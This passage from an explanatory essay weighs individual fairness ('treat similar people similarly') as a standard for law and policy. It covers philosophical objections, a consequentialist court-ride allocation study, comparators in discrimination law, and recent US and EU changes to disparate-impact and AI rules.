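The experiments above use benchmark datasets and simulations, not decisions by a lender or employer that has adopted a fairness metric. Olson and colleagues write that the difficulty of learning the metric has prevented widespread adoption, even in personalised medicine, where adjusting predictions by group would defeat the purpose. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) reports that deployed systems show inconsistencies between individuals even when their overall fairness figures look acceptable.

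Measuring individual fairness is easier to adopt than enforcing it, since any developer can calculate AIF360's consistency score without agreement on a task-specific similarity metric. Some institutions may also use a similarity metric but keep it secret, so outsiders could not check the distances or the decisions based on them.

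## Is "treat similar people similarly" an adequate standard for law and policy?

Philosophers trace "treat like cases alike" to Aristotle, and lawyers argued about it long before computer scientists did. Anyone making individual fairness a legal standard would have to answer several of their objections. Some critics argue that a rule can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair. Others find the principle empty until someone has decided who is similar, and still others would rather judge a policy by its results.

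### Treating everyone equally badly

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that individual fairness is a useful check but cannot define fairness. In one of Fleisher's examples, an admissions system recommends rejecting every applicant. Similar people get the same result, yet applicants who would have done well can rightly complain. In another, the designers of an individually fair score for the risk of reoffending add the same amount to everyone's score for no reason. Scores of 0.2 and 0.3 might become 0.5 and 0.6. The difference is still 0.1, so the Lipschitz condition still holds, but both defendants look far more dangerous than they are.

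A defender could reply that these systems are unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher answers that fairness usually requires treating people in ways that one could justify to them, and that a rejected applicant who called their treatment unfair would be using the word correctly.

The examples are valid objections to individual fairness as a definition, but weaker objections to the framework Dwork and colleagues proposed, which also minimises the decision-maker's loss. A university that wants good students loses by rejecting them all. But minimising loss protects people only while their interests match the decision-maker's. A court that loses nothing by detaining harmless defendants has little reason to keep risk scores low.

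Group fairness handles these examples no better. Rejecting everyone equalises approval rates and error rates across groups, and raising every score equally leaves the gap between group averages unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls accounts of this kind comparative, because they look at how an algorithm assesses one person or group relative to another. A comparative standard needs a second standard for the level of treatment, such as a requirement that risk scores match actual rates of reoffending. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes maxmin fairness, an alternative that needs no similarity metric and gives priority to the most disadvantaged individuals.

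### Lotteries and cut-offs

How a decision was made often matters in law, while the Lipschitz condition constrains only the probabilities of outcomes. Cerbone reports a puzzle that Dwork raised in conversation with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. One interviewer picks a letter at random and rejects everyone whose name begins with it. Another rejects everyone whose name begins with A because he dislikes the letter. Dwork asks whether the second case is also random, since the chance event could have happened twenty years earlier, when the parents chose the name.

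The Lipschitz condition separates the two cases because it applies to each applicant's chance of rejection once the decision-maker has their data. The first interviewer gives every applicant a 1 in 26 chance of rejection. The second is certain to reject Anna but not an otherwise identical Beth.

The second puzzle is harder for the framework. A judge has ten offenders to sentence and only five prison beds. Choosing five at random seems unacceptable, but people tend to accept it if the judge hears the cases in random order, imprisons the first five offenders and releases the rest because the prison is full. Each offender has a 50% chance of prison either way, so the condition cannot distinguish the two procedures. Courts have to give a reason for each sentence, and a fair lottery does not provide one.

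Legal cut-offs conflict with this standard because they treat nearly identical people differently. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan (2018) that a formal version of "like cases alike" would forbid a minimum driving age. If two people are born a day apart, then for one day only one of them may drive. A lottery for licences would satisfy the Lipschitz condition but would be absurd. Placing the two people at distance 1 would also satisfy it, but then the metric would copy the rule it was meant to test. Legislators accept this kind of unfairness because a fixed age is easy to know and enforce.

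*On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, an essay on precedent, points out that courts also deliberately treat different cases alike to serve other goals when they follow earlier decisions. The Lipschitz condition allows this, because it never requires a rule to distinguish between people. The framework therefore suits advertising or competitive selection better than sentencing or age limits.

### Is the principle empty?

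In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the law professor Peter Westen argued that "likes should be treated alike" has no content of its own. Applying it requires outside values to determine which people are alike, and once we have those values, the principle is superfluous. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes Westen's claim that statements of equality reduce to simpler statements of rights. For example, if every applicant with an 80% chance of repaying has a right to a loan, saying that they all have an equal right adds nothing.

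Cohen's *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?* explains how this affects US constitutional law. Courts take the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection of the laws to mean that the state must treat people alike if they are "similarly situated", but the idea of equality doesn't determine which people are similarly situated.

Fleisher makes the same point about similarity metrics using an example of two universities. One trains an admissions system on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The system predicts success accurately, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores, partly because they have had less access to test preparation. Its metric might treat a Black applicant with 1250 points as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Either system would count as individually fair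 under some similarity metric. The systems differ morally because of the reasons for using race, which similarity alone cannot provide.

Westen is right that the principle cannot choose the metric, but the Lipschitz condition still adds something once the metric has been chosen. In the earlier example of three loan applicants, the condition allows the lender to approve all of them, refuse all of them, or approve them with probabilities of 100%, 90% and 70%. No list of what each applicant deserves separately is equivalent to this condition, because applicant b has a right to a chance of approval within 10 percentage points of a's, whatever a's chance is, and that right cannot be stated without comparing the two.

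Fleisher accepts a more modest version of this defence. Once people have made their moral judgements, they can combine them in a metric and use the Lipschitz condition to find decisions that contradict them. Publishing the metric, as Dwork and colleagues wanted, also lets others challenge those judgements. Any lending model embodies a judgement about which differences between applicants matter, but usually only its designers can find that judgement among the model's features and weights.

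Publishing a metric may not be enough to make it understandable. A Mahalanobis distance over 100 features has 5,050 separate weights, and few members of the public could interpret them. Letting people look up the distance between any two applicants, real or invented, would help more.

In *Proceed with Caution*, the philosophers Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach argue that deciding which cases are relevantly similar takes human deliberation. They want people who rely on algorithms to make these judgements themselves, and to suspend belief and gather more information when they are unsure. A public metric is compatible with this view if officials can reconsider a distance in unusual cases, but not if they calculate every distance automatically and treat it as final.

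### Values that do not fit on one scale

Fleisher also argues that some tasks have no accurate metric. For example, an admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and test scores. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and scores 20 points higher. The committee may reasonably remain undecided, even though Claire is now clearly a better candidate than before.

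Fleisher supposes that the metric measures each applicant's distance from an ideal student. If indecision between two applicants means that they are equally far from the ideal, then Claire is as far from it as Bridget both before and after the retake. But Claire's better score must also bring her closer to the ideal, and no set of distances can meet both requirements.

This shows that a single scale cannot reproduce the committee's preferences. The Lipschitz condition doesn't require a scale to do so, because the distance between two applicants only limits how much their chances of admission can differ. Suppose Bridget's distance from the ideal student is 0.30, and Claire's falls from 0.30 to 0.29. The committee can still give both the same chance of admission.

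The objection still leaves the difficulty of deciding how far apart Bridget and Claire are. One committee member might say 0 and another 0.3 without either being wrong. Ilvento suggests using the smaller number for minor disagreements, which is cautious but still a choice. Group measures avoid this problem because they require only people's outcomes and group membership.

### Choosing policies by their outcomes

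Consequentialists believe that only outcomes matter morally. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) contrasts this view with theories that forbid some actions whatever the results. Such theories in effect restrict the set of policies a decision-maker may choose from, as the Lipschitz condition does. Critics object that such restrictions are hard to justify and sometimes lead to worse outcomes.

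*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) turned the consequentialist view into a method. Its example is a hypothetical programme that gives people free rides to court. Missing a court date can lead to an arrest warrant and weeks or months in jail, and some people miss theirs because they have no transport.

The researchers used data on 22,283 cases handled by the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, between 2017 and 2019. They used the earlier cases to estimate each client's chance of attending court without help. They assumed that everyone given a ride would attend and that rides cost $5 a mile. The obvious policy is to fund the rides that prevent the most missed appearances per dollar. With a budget of $80,000, this policy would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend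 to live farther from the courthouse.

Policymakers may be willing to give up some appearances for more equal spending. In the method, they state how much they value each outcome, and a linear program finds the best policy. Let p(x) be the share of clients with characteristics x, v(x, k) the probability that such a client gets action k, and r(x, k) the expected benefit. The program maximises

Σₓ Σₖ p(x) v(x, k) r(x, k) − Σ_g λ_g |S_g − S|

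subject to S ≤ b. Here S is average spending per client, S_g is average spending per client in group g, and b is the budget per client. Each λ_g sets the penalty for spending more or less on a group than on the average client. The absolute values become linear with helper variables, as they did for total variation. On an ordinary computer, the researchers solved random problems with 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five possible actions in one or two seconds.

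If nobody yet knows how well rides work, the method can learn this during the programme by repeatedly solving the linear program with updated estimates. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated this with white and Vietnamese clients, an average budget of $5 per client, and a choice of a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. A version that acts on optimistic estimates spent $1.64 per Vietnamese client with no penalty and $2.79 with a mild penalty (λ = 0.004), still well below the $5 average.

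### What a constraint protects

A large enough gain in court appearances outweighs the penalty for inequality between groups. The method also has no rule about individuals. Suppose five clients live near the courthouse, where a ride costs $10, and five live far away, where it costs $50. Each has a 40% chance of missing court without a ride and is certain to attend with one. The budget is $50.

| Policy | Chance of a ride, near | Chance of a ride, far | Extra appearances |
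|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise appearances | 100% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Spend equally on both groups | 50% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Give everyone the same chance | 17% | 17% | 0.7 |

In this example, the method sends all the money to nearby clients if λ is below 0.008 and splits it equally if λ is higher. Even equal spending gives a nearby client five times the chance of a distant client with the same need. If the similarity metric measures only need, all ten clients are at distance 0 from one another, and the Lipschitz condition requires the policy in the last row. The condition then forbids giving anyone a worse chance than an equally needy client, however much other people would gain.

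This protection reduces the extra appearances by two-thirds, and each missed court date may end in jail. A metric that counted the cost of a ride as a relevant difference would reduce the loss but give distant clients less protection. Officials would still have to decide whether living far from the courthouse should count against someone.

Officials can also combine the two approaches, because both programs choose probabilities. They could add the Lipschitz constraints to the Santa Clara program and maximise the public's stated preferences instead of a vendor's profit. The remaining disagreement is over whether a large enough total benefit should ever override the limit on how differently two people may be treated.

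Judging by outcomes does not avoid contested moral judgements either. Card and Smith conclude that no way of valuing outcomes is universally acceptable and that the choice is political. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, how to divide rides to court between Black and white residents when Black residents lived further away. Most would accept fewer court appearances overall to provide more rides to Black residents. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave each group about half the rides, but answers varied widely within each party. People may therefore find it as hard to agree on the penalty as on a metric.

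### Comparators in court

Discrimination law already compares similar people. In the United States, an employee without direct evidence of intentional discrimination often points to a comparator, a "similarly situated" colleague from outside the employee's group whom the employer treated better. Courts differ on how similar the two must be. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit required similarity "in all material respects".

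The EU's Racial Equality Directive (2000) defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow a claimant to rely on a hypothetical comparator. The training method SenSR similarly searches for invented counterparts, because the data may not include a suitable person.

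Ben-David and colleagues argue that every failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. A court could examine a pair of applicants, the distance between them and the chances each received as evidence, just as it would examine a comparator. But the legal test differs from the Lipschitz condition in several ways.

Discrimination law requires a link to a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The Lipschitz condition applies to every pair of people, including two white men with the same qualifications, so it would give many people a complaint they do not have now. Courts also treat comparability as a yes-or-no question. A woman who is slightly less experienced than her male comparator may lose her case even if the difference in pay is enormous, whereas the Lipschitz condition would allow only a small difference in treatment.

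Violations of the Lipschitz condition also require a different kind of proof. A court can see which applicants got loans, but the condition concerns their chances of getting one. If a lender gives two identical applicants a 60% chance each and then refuses one of them, the refusal is no evidence of a violation. To prove a violation, the rejected applicant would need access to the lender's probabilities, which are usually secret.

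### Disparate impact

US law also recognises disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026), the doctrine began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which did not require proof of intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains that the worker first identifies a practice that causes the disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. EU law on indirect discrimination has a similar structure.

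This is a test of group outcomes, but a similarity metric could help assess the employer's defence. By the earthmover theorem, no individually fair rule can produce a gap in selection rates larger than the earthmover distance between the groups. If that distance is 0.3 and the rates differ by 40 percentage points, the employer must be treating some pairs of applicants more differently than the metric allows. A gap within the limit would not clear the employer, because the metric might count differences unrelated to the job.

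The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order to end it "to the maximum degree possible" (Cooley, *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*). In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges (Dorsey & Whitney, *Disparate impact liability*, 2025). In December, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Other departments followed, including Education in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

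In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule ending its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 90 days after publication, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). If credit card steering like that in the 2011 paper happened today, the Bureau would look for intent to discriminate.

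In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional, partly because they "pressure employers to engage in race-based decisionmaking", as quoted in Mealey's *Justice Department Says EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Are 'Unconstitutional'* (2026). The EEOC has also asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

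None of this repeals Title VII. The National Law Review notes that workers can still sue, that the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and that several states intend to keep applying the doctrine. Federal agencies say that unequal outcomes can still help prove intentional discrimination. Comparing similar individuals could matter more in such cases, because a gap that an employer cannot explain by relevant differences is circumstantial evidence of intent.

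### When the law forbids awareness

Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to use group membership where fairness requires it, but US law often prohibits this. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII, also bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. If a college published a metric that treated a Black applicant with 1250 points as similar to a white applicant with 1400, the metric could be used as evidence against the college.

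The consequentialist method has the same difficulty. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that officials may not be allowed to allocate rides by race or ethnicity, and suggest using geography or socioeconomic status instead. This may work for rides, because distance from the courthouse causes much of the disparity, but it would not work in the earlier hiring example, where the same choice of subject means different things in different groups.

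European law is more permissive. The Racial Equality Directive lets member states take measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act (2024) classifies systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under strict safeguards, providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias, but this does not permit using the data in each decision. The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

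### Who could set the metric

None of the AI Act, the Racial Equality Directive, and Title VII specifies a similarity metric. There is no well-known case of a regulator or standards body adopting one for a particular task. The best-known numerical standard in this area, the four-fifths rule, compares selection rates between groups.

Cerbone suggests drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that rules are fair if people agree to them knowing that the same rules will apply to everyone. If applicants agreed on a metric in advance, they would have some reason to accept its results. Loan applicants cannot negotiate a metric with a bank, so a public body would have to do it for them. A legislature could decide which characteristics must never count, a regulator could consult the public and set the metric for each type of decision, and courts could hear challenges.

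Companies have good reasons not to do this voluntarily. The National Law Review advises employers to have lawyers direct any analysis of group disparities, so that legal privilege can keep unfavourable results out of court. A published metric would give rejected applicants a standard to use against the company. A company that sets its own metric also has an incentive to make the distances large. In the earlier lending example, multiplying every distance by ten left the constraint with no effect. Card and Smith expect banks to respond to any regulation by pursuing their own interests within the letter of the law.

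A regulator's metric would be vulnerable to changes of government. Dorsey & Whitney note that the Justice Department made its December 2025 changes without the usual public comment period. If the law allowed it, a later administration could replace a metric just as quickly, and the new metric could permit treatment that the old one had forbidden. Writing the metric into a statute would make it more stable but harder to correct.

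A regulator could start with judgements about particular pairs of people, since several of the learning methods can use these without a complete metric. Court rulings on comparators already provide some, but only from the few disputes that courts decide. The methods' guarantees for new people require pairs of people chosen at random, so a regulator would also need a panel to judge a random sample.
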